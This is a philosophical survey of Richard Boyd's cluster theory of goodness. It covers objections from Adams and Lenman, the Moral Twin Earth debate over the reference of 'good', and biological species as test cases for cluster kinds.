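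Robert Adams, who defended a theistic account of ethics, doubted the unity of value for a different reason. In *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good* (2003), he replied to Boyd's two-part critique of his book *Finite and Infinite Goods*. He granted that human well-being has a relatively good chance of being a causal cluster, because nearly everything that matters in a person's life affects everything else in it. But he thought other things are valuable too, such as great books, heroic deeds and the complexity of an ecosystem. The variety of life in a desert and the well-being of people do not form a single causal system, so if both are valuable for their own sake, the most basic kind of value is not a homeostatic cluster.

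A defender of Boyd could answer that books and deserts are valuable because they improve human lives. Adams thought this was backwards, since he held that a good life consists mainly in enjoying excellent things. Parents who want their child to enjoy great literature love both the child and the literature, and they wouldn't be satisfied if the child enjoyed just anything. Adams thought that excellent things share a resemblance to God, and Adams (2002) defined moral wrongness as being contrary to the commands of a supremely good and loving God. People can reject this theology and still accept his objection, which limits Boyd's theory to one part of what people call "good", though perhaps the part that matters most in politics and medicine.

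Adams also thought that Boyd expected too much from social reform. Boyd (2003), in *Finite beings, finite goods*, was inclined to see moral theory as largely "a branch of political economy, properly done". Adams replied that even in the best possible society, people would still die, lose votes and fail at things. He thought that ethics should be relevant to people who cannot change what happens, and that they can give their lives meaning by standing up for what is good even when doing so has no effect.

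### Evils that sustain themselves

Cruelty and domination can also form stable clusters. A ruler who terrifies villagers can tax them heavily and use the money to pay the soldiers who terrify them. Villagers who fear informers cannot trust one another enough to rebel. Causes like these tend to keep the features together, so a historian who finds some of them can predict the others. So if a cluster were good because it sustains itself, domination would be good too.

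Boyd's definition avoids this result because the properties in his cluster are things that satisfy human needs, and terror may be stable without satisfying the villagers' needs. His definition therefore relies mostly on the idea of a need to determine what is good, and homeostasis only explains why different needs belong together. A society that meets most people's needs very well by exploiting a small minority is a harder case. Boyd had in mind the needs of people generally, and he listed equality and mutual respect among the likely mechanisms, so he could say that the society would be better without the exploitation. But whether equality helps to hold human goods together is an empirical question. If exploitation held them together better, his definition would count the institutions that sustained the exploitation as good to that extent.

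The problem returns when we ask what makes "good" refer to this cluster. According to Adams, Boyd argued in 2003 that a word refers to something only if speakers have epistemic access to it and that access also helps explain the theoretical or practical successes of the practice in which they use the word. Talk about acids has helped chemists predict reactions because chemists had access to real features of acids. If talk about goodness has helped people care for one another because they had access to facts about well-being, "good" refers to the cluster of human goods.

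But moral talk has also helped ruling classes stay in power. Boyd admitted that "good" therefore has at least something very like a reference relation to "convenience for the ruling class". He wavered over whether this counted as partial reference, and he did not think anyone should admire such convenience. Adams said he would give up moral realism before accepting that the good was whatever suited the ruling class. He thought people identify goodness partly through love and admiration, so they may reject a proposed referent because they find it morally unacceptable.

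James Lenman raised a related doubt about the idea of success in *Science, Ethics and Observation* (2013). He imagined inviting Plato and Aristotle to tea and telling them about aeroplanes and modern medicine. They would agree that modern scientists must have discovered something, because they already knew that flying is hard. But if they heard that most countries have abolished slavery and that democracy has spread, Aristotle would be unimpressed and Plato would be appalled. Lenman concluded that people judge moral progress by the moral standards they already have, so if slavery had spread and people had come to approve of it, they would have called that progress too.

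Boyd's best reply is probably that people can recognise some successes without accepting modern morality. Plato and Aristotle could count a fall in child starvation as a success. But this reply again relies on needs that nearly everyone recognises, and it is weaker for democracy and equality, which many people have sincerely opposed.

### Why anyone should care

Some philosophers object that natural facts cannot give people reasons to act in the way that moral judgements seem to. Boyd accepted that knowing what is good does not necessarily motivate anyone. A nonhuman thinker could understand all the facts about goodness and be entirely indifferent to them, and he thought it at least logically possible for a human to be the same. He argued that normal people are motivated by sympathy. When they imagine being in someone else's place, they learn how well or badly that person is doing, and the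 same act of imagination usually makes them want to help. Someone without sympathy is therefore likely to be bad at judging what is good as well as unmoved by it. Boyd allowed for exceptions, such as con artists who understand other people's feelings through a theory of psychology.

Clustering plays little part in this explanation. It makes concern for goodness more practical, because a person who cares about several goods has to sacrifice one for another less often. But if someone wants none of these goods, the fact that they support one another gives that person no reason to want any.

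Boyd later sharpened this separation. He held that an anthropologist from another planet, with no commitment to human morality, could in principle confirm what our moral words refer to. Such a discovery would support the conditional advice that people should classify things this way if they want to work out how to care effectively about one another's well-being. Boyd added that people might hold their moral commitments somewhat tentatively until they were satisfied that they admired what "good" refers to.

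Adams objected that people ought always to be able to ask whether some natural property is really good, an attitude he called the critical stance. He and Boyd agreed that a sufficiently disturbing discovery about the referent of "good" should make people withdraw their commitment. On Adams's reading, Boyd would still hold that "good" refers to the disturbing property but would stop being committed to the good. Adams would instead conclude that "good" had not referred to that property, because he thought goodness must give people a reason to favour the things that have it.

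Lenman thought that Boyd had moved the central question of ethics into the step where people check whether they admire the referent of "good", and had said very little about how to make that check. This seems right, because investigation can show which goods support one another and which institutions help, but people still have to decide whether they want the word "good" to guide them towards that cluster.

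### The comparison with health

Paul Bloomfield (1997) defended moral realism in *Of Goodness and Healthiness* by arguing that goodness is real in the same way that health is. He began from the difference between being alive and being dead, which he thought nobody seriously doubts. Being alive requires some degree of health, so anyone who believes that life is real should also believe that health is.

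The philosopher Gilbert Harman had described someone who sees young people burning a cat and judges the act to be bad. Harman argued that the observer's psychology explains this judgement, so we need not suppose that badness exists. Bloomfield answered that health can be left out of explanations in a similar way. A physiologist could explain how someone jogs a mile by describing muscles, nerves and oxygen, without mentioning health. Doctors nevertheless learn to diagnose health from its signs, often so quickly that the diagnosis feels like an intuition. Bloomfield thought that people learn to read moral signs through similar training. Causing needless suffering is a sign of a bad character, just as being out of breath after a flight or two of stairs is a sign of a weak heart.

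Bloomfield also distinguished the standards of health from table manners. If everyone changed their minds about manners, a rude guest could become a polite one, but no agreement could make a man having a heart attack healthy. He argued that at least some moral standards are like those of health. For instance, some forms of abuse can permanently damage a child's character, whatever a society believes about bringing up children.

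The comparison shows that a property can be real even if it is hard to see and has vague boundaries. It is weaker as evidence that goodness is such a property. A doctor who wrongly calls a man healthy may learn of the mistake when the man collapses. Abuse also has observable effects, such as making the child more likely to grow up to abuse others, but counting this as damage to character requires a moral judgement. Bloomfield's theory also differs from Boyd's, whose cluster extends across a whole society. Bloomfield applied "good" primarily to people, as "healthy" applies primarily to organisms, and called acts good as signs or causes of goodness in people.

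### People and societies with different needs

Bloomfield expected moral advice to vary from person to person, as medical treatment often does, because what helps one person flourish may harm another. Boyd's theory gives a similar result. A deaf child and a hearing child both need friends, but the deaf child may need to learn sign language to make them. Teaching her to sign is good for the same reason that teaching another child to speak is good, so "good" means the same thing in both cases even though the right action differs.

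Whole societies can differ more deeply, because the needs themselves may change. Boyd applied his historical condition to goodness, so the cluster can survive such changes. Suppose people gradually come to need much less privacy, and their friendships, families and laws adjust. Their descendants could rightly call a house good that we would find unbearable. To apply "good" to that society, we would have to find out what its members need, what keeps those needs satisfied together, and how the arrangement grew out of earlier ones.

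The theory gives less guidance about beings whose needs have no such history. The cluster consists of human goods, so a species that had never needed friendship or control over its own life would fall outside it, even if its needs were met in a stable and mutually supporting way. People could extend "good" to that species because of the similarity, but the definition would not require it. Boyd expected the historical condition to produce more imaginary cases in which nothing settles whether "good" applies.

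Oppression makes the question harder, because it can change what people need. Suppose a ruling class raises servants to need their masters' approval, and after several generations the servants feel this need more strongly than any need for independence. If the cluster has only changed, the masters' approval has become one of the human goods, but if something else has replaced the cluster, the servants are missing what is good. Boyd could reply that the arrangement lacks mutual respect and probably depends on keeping the servants uneducated, since he thought mutual respect and education were among the mechanisms that unify human goods. But he would then be judging the new society by the mechanisms of the old cluster, and the historical condition allows the mechanisms to change too.

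## The Moral Twin Earth objection, 1991 to 2026

Boyd allowed the cluster behind "good" to change over time, so people in different ages could use the word for rather different arrangements of human goods. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons thought that such differences pose a problem for his whole account of reference. In a series of papers beginning in 1991, they described two communities that use "good" to guide their actions in the same way, but different natural properties regulate each community's use of the word. Boyd's theory seems to imply that the two communities are talking about different things, yet they appear to disagree.

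Merli (online 2020), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, traced the argument back to R. M. Hare, who held that people can have a real moral disagreement only if they mean the same thing by their words. In 1952 Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The islanders use a word to commend people, as English speakers use "good", but they apply it to those who collect the most scalps, while the missionary applies "good" to the meek. The two sides disagree about whom to admire, which they could not do if one word simply meant "meek" and the other "rich in scalps". Boyd's theory escapes Hare's version because Boyd denied that "good" means the same as any description. Horgan and Timmons therefore aimed their version at the causal link between the word and the world.

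### Two communities and one word

Horgan and Timmons called their target causal semantic naturalism. In *The Rules of "Goodness"*, Bloomfield (2003) describes it as the theory that each moral term rigidly designates, in Kripke's sense, the one natural property that causally regulates how humans use the term.

Moral Twin Earth is a distant planet whose inhabitants speak a language that sounds exactly like English. They use "good" and "right" to reason about well-being, normally act on their judgements about what is good, and treat these judgements as especially important in deciding what to do. Later writers added that the twins feel guilt and shame when they do what they call "wrong". But suppose that a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness overall, regulates the use of "good" on Earth, while a deontological property, such as being something that one could will everyone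 to do, regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. Horgan and Timmons suggested that the properties might differ because the twins feel guilt more readily, and sympathy less readily, than people on Earth do.

A traveller from Earth now meets a twin, and they discuss whether to kill one innocent person to save five others. The traveller says that the killing would be good, and the twin says that it would not. The argument runs as follows:

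1. If Boyd's theory is true, "good" refers in each community to the natural property that regulates that community's use of the word.
2. On Earth this property is consequentialist, and on Moral Twin Earth it is deontological.
3. So if Boyd's theory is true, the two words refer to different properties. The traveller and the twin can both be right, and their dispute is merely verbal.
4. Competent speakers who think about the case judge that the traveller and the twin really disagree.
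5. The two could not really disagree if their words referred to different properties.
6. So Boyd's theory is false.

The result is different for "water". If the traveller says that the liquid in a glass is not water and the twin on Putnam's planet says that it is, they can stop arguing once they learn that one word refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. But the traveller and the moral twin could learn everything about what causes them to use their two words as they do and still argue about the killing.

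The same could happen between us and our descendants. If their needs and institutions change enough, a different cluster may come to regulate what they call "good". Premise 1 implies that their word would then have a new referent, and anyone today who condemned one of their practices would be changing the subject. If Horgan and Timmons are right about the twins, the subject stays the same as long as our descendants still use the word to guide their choices.

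Some philosophers have turned this result into a general thesis called referential stability. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* states that, necessarily, if someone has a concept that plays practical role R, that concept denotes property P. The practical role of a concept is its connection with intentions, emotions and other states that lead to action. "Water" is not stable in this way, since the word can play the same role in two places but refer to a different liquid in each. If the thesis is true, normative words would keep their reference across communities more stably than descriptive words do.

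The thesis does not specify which property P is. It implies that the traveller and the twin are talking about the same property, but leaves them to argue about whether the killing has it. So a person who relied on the thesis to re-extend "good" would have to use moral argument to work out which cases are good, because studying what causes people to use the word would not settle it.

### Whether the case fits Boyd's theory

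Causal semantic naturalism may not be quite what Boyd believed. Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, pointed out that it requires a single regulating property, whereas Boyd thought that a cluster of properties regulates "good". This matters for premise 2, because the traveller and the twin may be in the position of Boyd's utilitarian and Kantian. They probably agree about most thefts, lies and acts of kindness, and differ over rare cases in which killing someone would save more people. A single cluster might regulate both words, and might leave it indeterminate whether such a killing is good.

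Horgan and Timmons could reply by making the communities more different. If the twins have different emotions, they may also have different needs, and then different goods may hold together in their society. Bloomfield's answer to this version was that "healthy" is a better model for "good" than "water" is, partly because goodness and health both come in degrees and have opposites. On this model, both communities may be right about how to live if there is a relevant difference between humans and twins, but otherwise at least one of them is mistaken.

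Bloomfield presented this as an alternative to Boyd, but "healthy" was Boyd's own example of a cluster kind, so a defender of Boyd could accept it. It explains why the right advice may differ between planets. For example, a temperature of 38.5°C is normal for a cat and a fever in a person, and a vet and a doctor who know this do not disagree. But the traveller and the twin are discussing the same killing, and they still seem to disagree after accounting for all the differences between their species.

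In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Pekka Väyrynen defends Boyd without changing the model. He argues that Horgan and Timmons left out Boyd's requirement of epistemic access, which says that what people say with a word must tend over time to become approximately true of its referent. A property that prompts people to use the word "good" is therefore its referent only if at least some of those people are fairly good at finding out about that property.

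If both communities keep reasoning about what is good, without bias, and their views converge for reasons other than luck, the likely explanation is that the same property regulated both words from the start and the communities had rival theories of it. Boyd explained past disagreements about slavery and the divine right of kings in this way. When the views converge like this, his theory agrees with the intuition that the two words share a referent, and the objection fails.

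Väyrynen thinks convergence is more likely here than Putnam's story suggests. Nobody on Earth has come across XYZ, but people in both moral communities constantly come across acts that have both properties in question and acts that have neither. Their beliefs about what is good should therefore overlap a great deal.

If the communities never converge, moral realism implies that at most one of them is getting closer to the truth about moral goodness. Väyrynen argues that the communities must then differ in some way. "Good" may play different roles in their lives, one community may have started with too many false beliefs, or its methods may be unreliable on this subject. Each difference makes it less obvious that the two communities use the word to refer to the same thing. A community whose careful reasoning leads it steadily away from goodness may be reasoning well about something else, which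 Väyrynen calls "quoodness".

One objection is that both communities might improve, but only at judging acts that have both properties. Väyrynen replies that they would still disagree about why those acts are good. The traveller would say that a gift to a hospital would not be good if it made nobody happier, while the twin might say that it would still be good. At least one of them would be wrong, so their views would again fail to converge.

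Väyrynen's argument is open to challenge because it measures both communities against a single property, moral goodness. Horgan and Timmons can say that each community starts with mostly true beliefs about its own property and studies that property reliably. They had already stipulated that both use the same reliable methods of moral inquiry equally well. There would then be no failure to explain, because the communities would be succeeding at different inquiries. Väyrynen could reply that it is no longer obvious in such a case that they refer to the same property, and that seems right. But the traveller and the twin still have to decide whether to kill the one person, and they still seem to be in conflict about it.

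Väyrynen's reply keeps the cluster account and makes the stability of "good" depend on whether moral inquiry would converge. Boyd accepted the risk of non-convergence when he allowed that "good" might refer partly to each of two arrangements.

The requirement of epistemic access also helps answer a different objection from Geirsson, who imagined explorers finding animals that look exactly like tigers but turn out to be reptiles. He argued that Boyd would have to call them tigers, because the same visible features prompt people to use the word. But zoologists also say that tigers are warm-blooded and suckle their young, and further study would make these beliefs truer of the mammals and not of the reptiles, so Boyd's formula favours the mammals.

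### Intuitions about an invented language

Premise 4 relies on what English speakers think about a language that nobody speaks. In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) asked what evidence should constrain a theory of what normative words mean. She doubted that speakers' sense of what words mean is good evidence about a language that a philosopher has made up. It is good evidence about their own language because they know how to use that language, but they have no such competence in the invented one. An English speaker might be able to say whether "good" applies to the killing, but has no special authority about what the twins' word means.

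Putnam's argument can survive this doubt because it only requires English speakers to judge, in their own language, that XYZ would not be water. Horgan and Timmons's argument requires a judgement that compares words in two languages.

The story can also be told without a second language. Suppose that half of the English-speaking world gradually changes its emotions and habits until the deontological property regulates what people there call "good". Everyone still speaks English competently. If the two halves argued about killing one person to save five, it would be hard to maintain that they were no longer discussing the same question. This version is also closer to how re-extension usually happens, since people mostly inherit their value words from earlier speakers of the same language.

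*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* extends the objection to a single person. It builds on Paul Boghossian's story about Peter, who unknowingly moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth. After a while he has two concepts that he expresses with "water", one for each liquid. He sees a lake that he thinks contains water, remembers a lake on Earth, and concludes that both lakes contain water. On a causal theory of content, he has confused two concepts, and no amount of thinking would reveal the mistake. In the moral version, Simon moves to a planet where a different property regulates the word "ought". He might remember that he ought to visit his brother, notice that he ought to help a neighbour, and conclude that there are two things he ought to do. Both thoughts guide him in the same way, but on the causal theory they may have different contents.

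This argument does not depend on who disagrees with whom, so it avoids many of the replies to Horgan and Timmons. However, Peter's story raises the same problem for "water". Someone who thinks that Peter can confuse two liquids without being irrational may say the same about Simon, so this argument gives less reason than the original to distinguish value words from the names of substances.

Other defenders of Boyd accept that people have the intuition but say that it is mistaken. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes critics who hold that the traveller and the twin do not disagree, whatever we feel. In 2015, Horgan and Timmons answered one attempt to discredit the intuitions, arguing that the best explanation of why people have them is that they are correct. This argument depends on the rival explanations being worse. One simple rival is that people may notice that the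 traveller and the twin want to do incompatible things, and assume from this that their words have the same referent.

Doubts about the Moral Twin Earth intuitions defend the cluster account against the objection but give no new reason to believe the account. If we cannot trust judgements about what another community's moral words refer to, we also cannot use those judgements to show that "good" refers to a cluster of properties.

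### Properties that are easier to refer to

Horgan and Timmons described their method as a recipe that works against almost any naturalist form of moral realism. One takes whatever the theory says determines the reference of "good" and imagines two communities that differ in that respect but both use the word to guide action. In *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000), they replied to David Copp, who had looked for ways around the argument. They thought his attempts only made the difficulties easier to see.

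The recipe does not work so easily if part of what determines reference is the same everywhere. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed a theory of this sort in 2016. They relied on an idea popularized by David Lewis, that some properties are more eligible than others to be what words refer to because they mark more important divisions in the world. Green is more eligible than Goodman's grue, for example, so "green" refers to green although past usage fits both. If one moral property is much more eligible than its rivals, the traveller and the twin may both refer to it, in which case the one whose usage fits it less well is making mistakes about it.

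This would explain how "good" can be stable, but it requires a reason to think that some moral property is that eligible. Boyd's cluster seems a poor candidate if eligibility belongs mainly to the properties of fundamental physics, such as electric charge. It is a better candidate if a property can be eligible because it supports explanation and prediction, since Boyd thought that this is what makes a kind natural. But the twins might have a cluster of their own that explains their society just as well.

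Someone who combines eligibility with Boyd's view can still say that "good" refers to a cluster, but they must give up the claim that causal regulation alone connects the word to it. Their instructions for re-extending "good" would then move back towards the model of water. People would look for the most important division near their present usage, and they might have to reject much of that usage.

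### Disagreement without a shared referent

Premise 5 is that the traveller and the twin cannot really disagree if their words refer to different properties. Geirsson noticed that Horgan and Timmons assumed this without arguing for it. His intuition was that the words refer to different properties but that the speakers can still disagree morally.

One explanation is that the traveller and the twin disagree in attitude, because the traveller wants people to carry out the killing and the twin wants them not to. Another is that each is proposing how to use "good". Suppose two councillors argue about whether a converted bus is a house. They know everything about the bus, but houses get a school place and rubbish collection, so it matters a great deal whether they call the bus a house. Since "good" guides action in both communities, the traveller and the twin have at least as much reason to care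 about what they call good.

Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, found a disagreement in belief as well. They distinguished a dispute, which is an exchange of words, from a disagreement, in which two people have incompatible beliefs about some question. Their characters are Sonya, from Earth, and Kano, from another world. Suppose that in Kano's language "conscious" means "able to speak". He says that torturing conscious beings for fun is acceptable, and Sonya objects. They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because he accepts the torture of beings that can speak, she rejects the torture of conscious beings, and some beings are both.

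Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says that it is not. Elliott and Isserow grant, for the sake of argument, that the two words pick out different properties and that both statements are true. Sonya presumably also believes that there are usually weighty reasons to give to charity, apart from any benefit to the giver, and Kano does not. Neither needs a moral concept to think about the weight of reasons, so on this point one believes what the other denies. The original story makes such conflicts likely because what the two communities call "obligatory" plays a similar role in their lives, but they apply the word to different acts.

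Elliott and Isserow were defending analytic naturalism, which differs from Boyd's view. On this theory, the meaning of "obligatory" comes from the word's role in ordinary moral thinking, and the word refers to whatever fits that role best. The theory therefore gives up the claim that causes determine what a moral word refers to, although a cluster of human goods could still turn out to fit the role. Horgan and Timmons had objected in 2009 that on such a theory, beings with a different ordinary morality could not have our moral concepts. Elliott and Isserow replied that anyone who understands one moral theory can understand another by rearranging its parts, and that people must already be able to do this because they sometimes disagree with their own community's morality.

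A follower of Boyd could borrow the account of disagreement without the theory of meaning, as long as "reason" refers to the same thing in both communities. Horgan and Timmons's recipe threatens this too, since one can imagine that different properties regulate "reason" and "ought" in the two communities as well. Elliott and Isserow answered that the two systems of thought would still include incompatible claims about the non-normative world. They gave no example, and one is hard to find. Sonya and Kano could both correctly predict how people on each planet behave, which would leave them no fact about behaviour to dispute.

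If any of these explanations works, the cluster account of reference survives and premise 5 fails. The drawback is that the referent of "good" then matters less to moral argument. Even if scholars showed that our descendants' word refers to a different cluster from ours, we could go on condemning what they do.

### Knowing what is good and deciding what to do

Timothy Williamson is willing to let the two communities refer to different properties. Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, argued that philosophers should study normative language as part of language in general, which makes it harder to justify a special rule of reference for "good". His 2025 book *Good as Usual* defended moral realism at greater length and discussed Sharon Street's argument that, on a view like Boyd's, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes could decide which community uses "good" in the better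 sense. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, reports Williamson's answer that even if the communities do not disagree, both may be stating mind-independent truths. Boyd had said much the same in 1988.

Williamson's answer leaves the cluster account intact but gives up referential stability. On that answer, Horgan and Timmons may have shown that a realist must allow several subjects called "good", but not that any of them is unreal.

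Clarke-Doane agrees but thinks this does not solve the practical problem. Suppose the traveller learns everything about both subjects. He knows that he ought to kill the one person to save the five and that he ought-twin not to, where "ought-twin" stands for the property that the twins' word picks out. He still has to decide which to follow. It does not help to say that he ought to do what he ought, because it is equally true that he ought-twin to do what he ought-twin.

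The problem remains even if eligibility guarantees that everyone refers to the same property. Clarke-Doane repeats an example from Matti Eklund about two communities with different words for "tasty". One word might pick out a more eligible property, perhaps because that community likes food containing a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that its members have better taste in food. Similarly, the traveller could learn that "ought" refers to the more eligible of two properties and still not know whether to kill.

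One could reply that knowing what one ought to do is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if this is a factual claim about "settling", the twins have their own relation, settling-twin, and the same choice arises again. If it expresses a commitment to act, the commitment ends the choice without any further fact. He thinks only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because they treat the judgement that one ought to do something as a decision or a similar state, not as a belief about a property. On that view "ought" does not refer to a cluster, so anyone who adopts it must give up the cluster account of "ought".

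Lenman's complaint about Boyd, that people must still check whether they admire what "good" refers to, therefore seems to apply to any theory on which moral judgements state facts. So people re-extending an old value word could learn exactly which new cases it covers and still have to choose between acting on it and acting on a successor.

Clarke-Doane also suspects that people may not need normative knowledge to decide what to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, he says, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good. This seems right about the child, because everyone already knows which facts matter. But a person who meets an unfamiliar kind of creature may not know whether to look for signs of pain, friendship or something else, and would first need some idea of what can be good for it.

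## Species and social kinds as test cases, 1991 to 2008

Boyd's theory of goodness applies his general theory of kinds, which philosophers have tested mostly on species. Species are a better test than the imaginary case of Moral Twin Earth because biologists can check whether a classification leads to good predictions. Boyd regarded species as the standard examples of natural kinds, so if his theory failed for them, there would be little reason to trust it about "healthy" or "good".

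### Fitting categories to causes

Boyd illustrated accommodation, the fit between classifications and causes, with the colour of flames. A chemist who holds several sodium salts in a flame sees it turn yellow each time, and predicts that the next sodium salt will do the same. The prediction works because all sodium atoms have the same arrangement of electrons, which give off yellow light as they lose the energy they gained from the flame. Sorting the salts by appearance would lead to worse predictions, because sodium chloride and potassium chloride are both white crystals, but potassium turns a flame lilac.

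Boyd traced the problem to Locke. If people group substances by arbitrary lists of visible qualities, they have no reason even to guess that the next sample will have the same hidden structure as earlier ones. As a remedy, Locke sometimes suggested that naturalists should define each substance by the qualities they find constantly together.

Boyd argued in 1991 that every induction depends on accommodation, in mature sciences as much as in new ones. Data support a theory only if they also count against its serious rivals, and scientists judge which rivals are serious by how well they fit existing beliefs. Because some of those beliefs will turn out to be false, people cannot know which categories to use before they investigate, and they have to revise them as they learn more. Boyd thought even philosophers who doubt that science reveals unobservable things could accept this argument by treating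 theories as records of which inductions have worked.

Ereshefsky and Matthen (2005), in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History*, described three steps by which taxonomists revise their categories. Taxonomists first compare specimens by their visible traits and look for clusters. They then look for the causes that maintain each cluster. Finally, they adjust how much each trait counts based on those causes, and repeat the process until nothing more needs changing.

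One sort of hemlock is a low mountain shrub, and another is a tall tree that grows lower down. They look like two species, but botanists count them as one because an offshoot of either plant takes on the other form when it grows in the other place. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* live in overlapping areas and are almost impossible to tell apart by eye, but they are two species because each mates only with its own kind. Ereshefsky and Matthen agreed that Boyd's theory fits this way of classifying organisms well, but they went on to reject the theory.

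### What holds a species together

Boyd lists gene exchange, shared selection pressures and developmental constraints among the homeostatic mechanisms for species. Gene exchange keeps neighbouring populations alike. When wolves from two valleys breed, a useful gene that arose in one valley can spread to the other. Barriers to breeding with other species keep foreign genes out. Boyd thought this was why biologists mention interbreeding when they define sexually reproducing species.

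Genes must also work with the other genes in the population. Ruth Millikan, whose theory of kinds emphasises history, wrote in *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (online 2014) that she had in mind a homeostasis of the gene pool over time, caused by the strict demands on any new gene. For instance, a gene for longer wings is little use to a bird whose other genes build muscles too weak to flap them. Such demands hold together traits that depend on one another.

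Shared selection pressures keep animals similar even when they never meet. Polar bears in Canada and Russia both need to keep warm and catch seals, so selection keeps thick fat and pale fur common in both places. Wilson and colleagues thought that many members of a species are united only by responding separately to similar pressures.

Developmental constraints limit the forms an embryo can grow into. Almost all mammals, from mice to giraffes, have seven neck bones, so a zoologist who discovers a new mouse can be fairly sure that it has seven too. Boyd also included the effects of organisms on their own surroundings. Beavers build dams, for example, and the ponds behind them favour young beavers that swim well.

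A species does not need every mechanism on the list. Some whiptail lizards are all female and reproduce without mating, so gene exchange cannot keep them alike. They resemble one another because each lizard inherits a copy of its mother's genes, and because selection and development affect all of them in similar ways. This flexibility lets the theory cover many species. It also raises the questions of how to tell one mechanism from another and whether a kind needs a mechanism at all, which philosophers took up later.

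### Stable differences within a species

Boyd wrote in 1999 that the members of a species are often fairly uniform, so biologists can learn about almost all of them from a small sample. Ereshefsky and Matthen objected that many species include sharply different forms. A May beetle is a grub, then a pupa, then a winged adult. In some ant species, soldiers can be nearly 200 times the size of workers. A slime mould begins as separate amoebae, which come together into a slug about a millimetre long and later form a stalk topped with spores. If overall similarity decided membership, biologists would have to put caterpillars in one species and butterflies in another.

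Boyd's theory allows members of a kind to lack some typical properties, but this does not fully answer the objection. In the triplewart seadevil, a deep-sea fish, males and females differ so much that the few traits they share would probably not distinguish the species from its relatives. The differences are also regular. Men's heights vary continuously, but males and females appear as two distinct forms in every generation, and biologists want to know why.

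Selection often maintains differences within a population. If very fast animals and very strong ones both survive better than animals that are moderately fast and strong, selection favours the two extremes. The biologist E. O. Wilson explained ant castes by the different emergencies a colony faces. He predicted that the more specialised and efficient a caste is, the smaller its share of the colony will be. This explains a proportion, which is a property of the colony and not of any single ant. Ereshefsky and Matthen concluded that biologists should explain how traits are distributed across a population and treat uniformity as a special case, a view they called population structure theory.

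To find similarity beneath such differences, Boyd had already proposed that the cluster for a species contains conditional properties, such as having a certain trait if female and in the aquatic stage. On this proposal, a grub and an adult beetle are alike because they share the property of having wings if adult. Ereshefsky and Matthen warned that conditional properties could become a "universal solvent" that makes all variation disappear. Bees and apes, for example, would share the property of having antennae if their genes are of one sort and hair if they are of another.

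A defender of Boyd can reply that a conditional property counts only if a single mechanism produces all the forms. Ereshefsky and Matthen thought that this would rule out the sexes of mammals, which have different chromosomes and develop differently. But this conclusion seems hasty. Mammal embryos of both sexes start with the same undeveloped sex organs, and a gene on the Y chromosome normally makes these develop into testes. In 1991 geneticists added this gene to mouse embryos with two X chromosomes, and some of them developed as males. So it makes sense to say, at least in some respects, how a female mouse would have developed if she had been male.

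Asking what a particular female would have been like as a male makes less sense for other animals. In *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism*, Manolo Martínez endorsed Magnus's doubt that this question always has a factual answer. The events that brought the female into existence may be the same ones that determined her sex.

Another defence is to make the kinds smaller, so that male elk are a kind and elk are not. Male elk share many traits, including large antlers. But Ereshefsky and Matthen pointed out that the antlers probably evolved through competition for mates, so biologists cannot explain them without mentioning female elk.

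Magnus tried to keep the whole species in one kind by appealing to the mechanism that produces its members. If someone notices a cluster of female cats, for example, the mechanism behind it is mating between cats, which also produces males, so males belong to the kind too. Martínez replied that mating also produces mutants, and the descendants of some mutants become new species. If everything the mechanism produces belongs to the kind, the kind will include those new species.

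Martínez compared a species with a cell. A cell's nucleus looks nothing like its mitochondria, but a biologist who finds one can expect to find the other. Likewise, one who finds a queen ant can expect to find workers. Martínez proposed that properties cluster when the presence of some carries information about the presence of others, whether or not a single animal has them all. This version drops the requirement that members of a kind resemble one another but keeps Boyd's point that clusters make prediction possible.

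Wilson and colleagues held that several features that affect one another typically define a biological kind, so they took the variation that rules out a traditional essence as a reason to accept the cluster account. Ereshefsky and Matthen's examples refute a theory on which a new animal belongs to a species only if it closely resembles a typical member, but they are weaker evidence against a theory that also covers how the different forms depend on one another.

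### Common descent

Many biologists think that ancestry decides which species an organism belongs to. Suppose explorers on a remote island find birds that match house sparrows in anatomy, song and even genes, and could breed with them, but are descended from quite different birds. On the ancestry view, they are a different species that happens to look the same. If similarity decided instead, they would be house sparrows, and a vet could treat them using what vets know about sparrows.

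Suppose that ordinary sparrows on another island slowly lose their song, their colours and their ability to fly. Taxonomists called cladists, who classify organisms by the branching of their ancestry, allow a group to keep its identity however much its traits change. Ereshefsky and Matthen thought that a cluster kind must cease to exist once it loses the properties that support prediction. Boyd's historical condition reduces this conflict because it allows a cluster to survive gradual changes in its properties, but it does not help with lookalikes that have a separate origin.

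Boyd discussed a species that had arisen more than once, through separate crosses between other species. He was willing to count the separate lineages as one species because they tended to evolve in similar ways. Ereshefsky and Matthen replied that the two main schools of taxonomy reject groups with separate origins as artificial, because a species can evolve only if parents pass on information to their offspring. A useful mutation cannot spread between unconnected lineages, so they do not evolve as a unit. This objection is awkward for Boyd because he thought that philosophers should let scientific theories determine what defines a kind.

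However, taxonomists do not always follow this principle. The plant *Tragopogon miscellus*, a kind of goatsbeard, arose several times in the north-western United States during the twentieth century from crosses between the same two European species, and botanists give all these plants one name.

Wilson and colleagues answered the objection by accepting that descent and reproduction partly define species membership. They thought the cluster account could include these relations. On this version, the island birds lack something that house sparrows have, and biologists have to decide how much the difference matters. Someone testing a medicine could reasonably ignore it, but someone studying how sparrows spread around the world could not. If descent always outweighed everything else, though, the rest of the cluster would only be evidence of ancestry.

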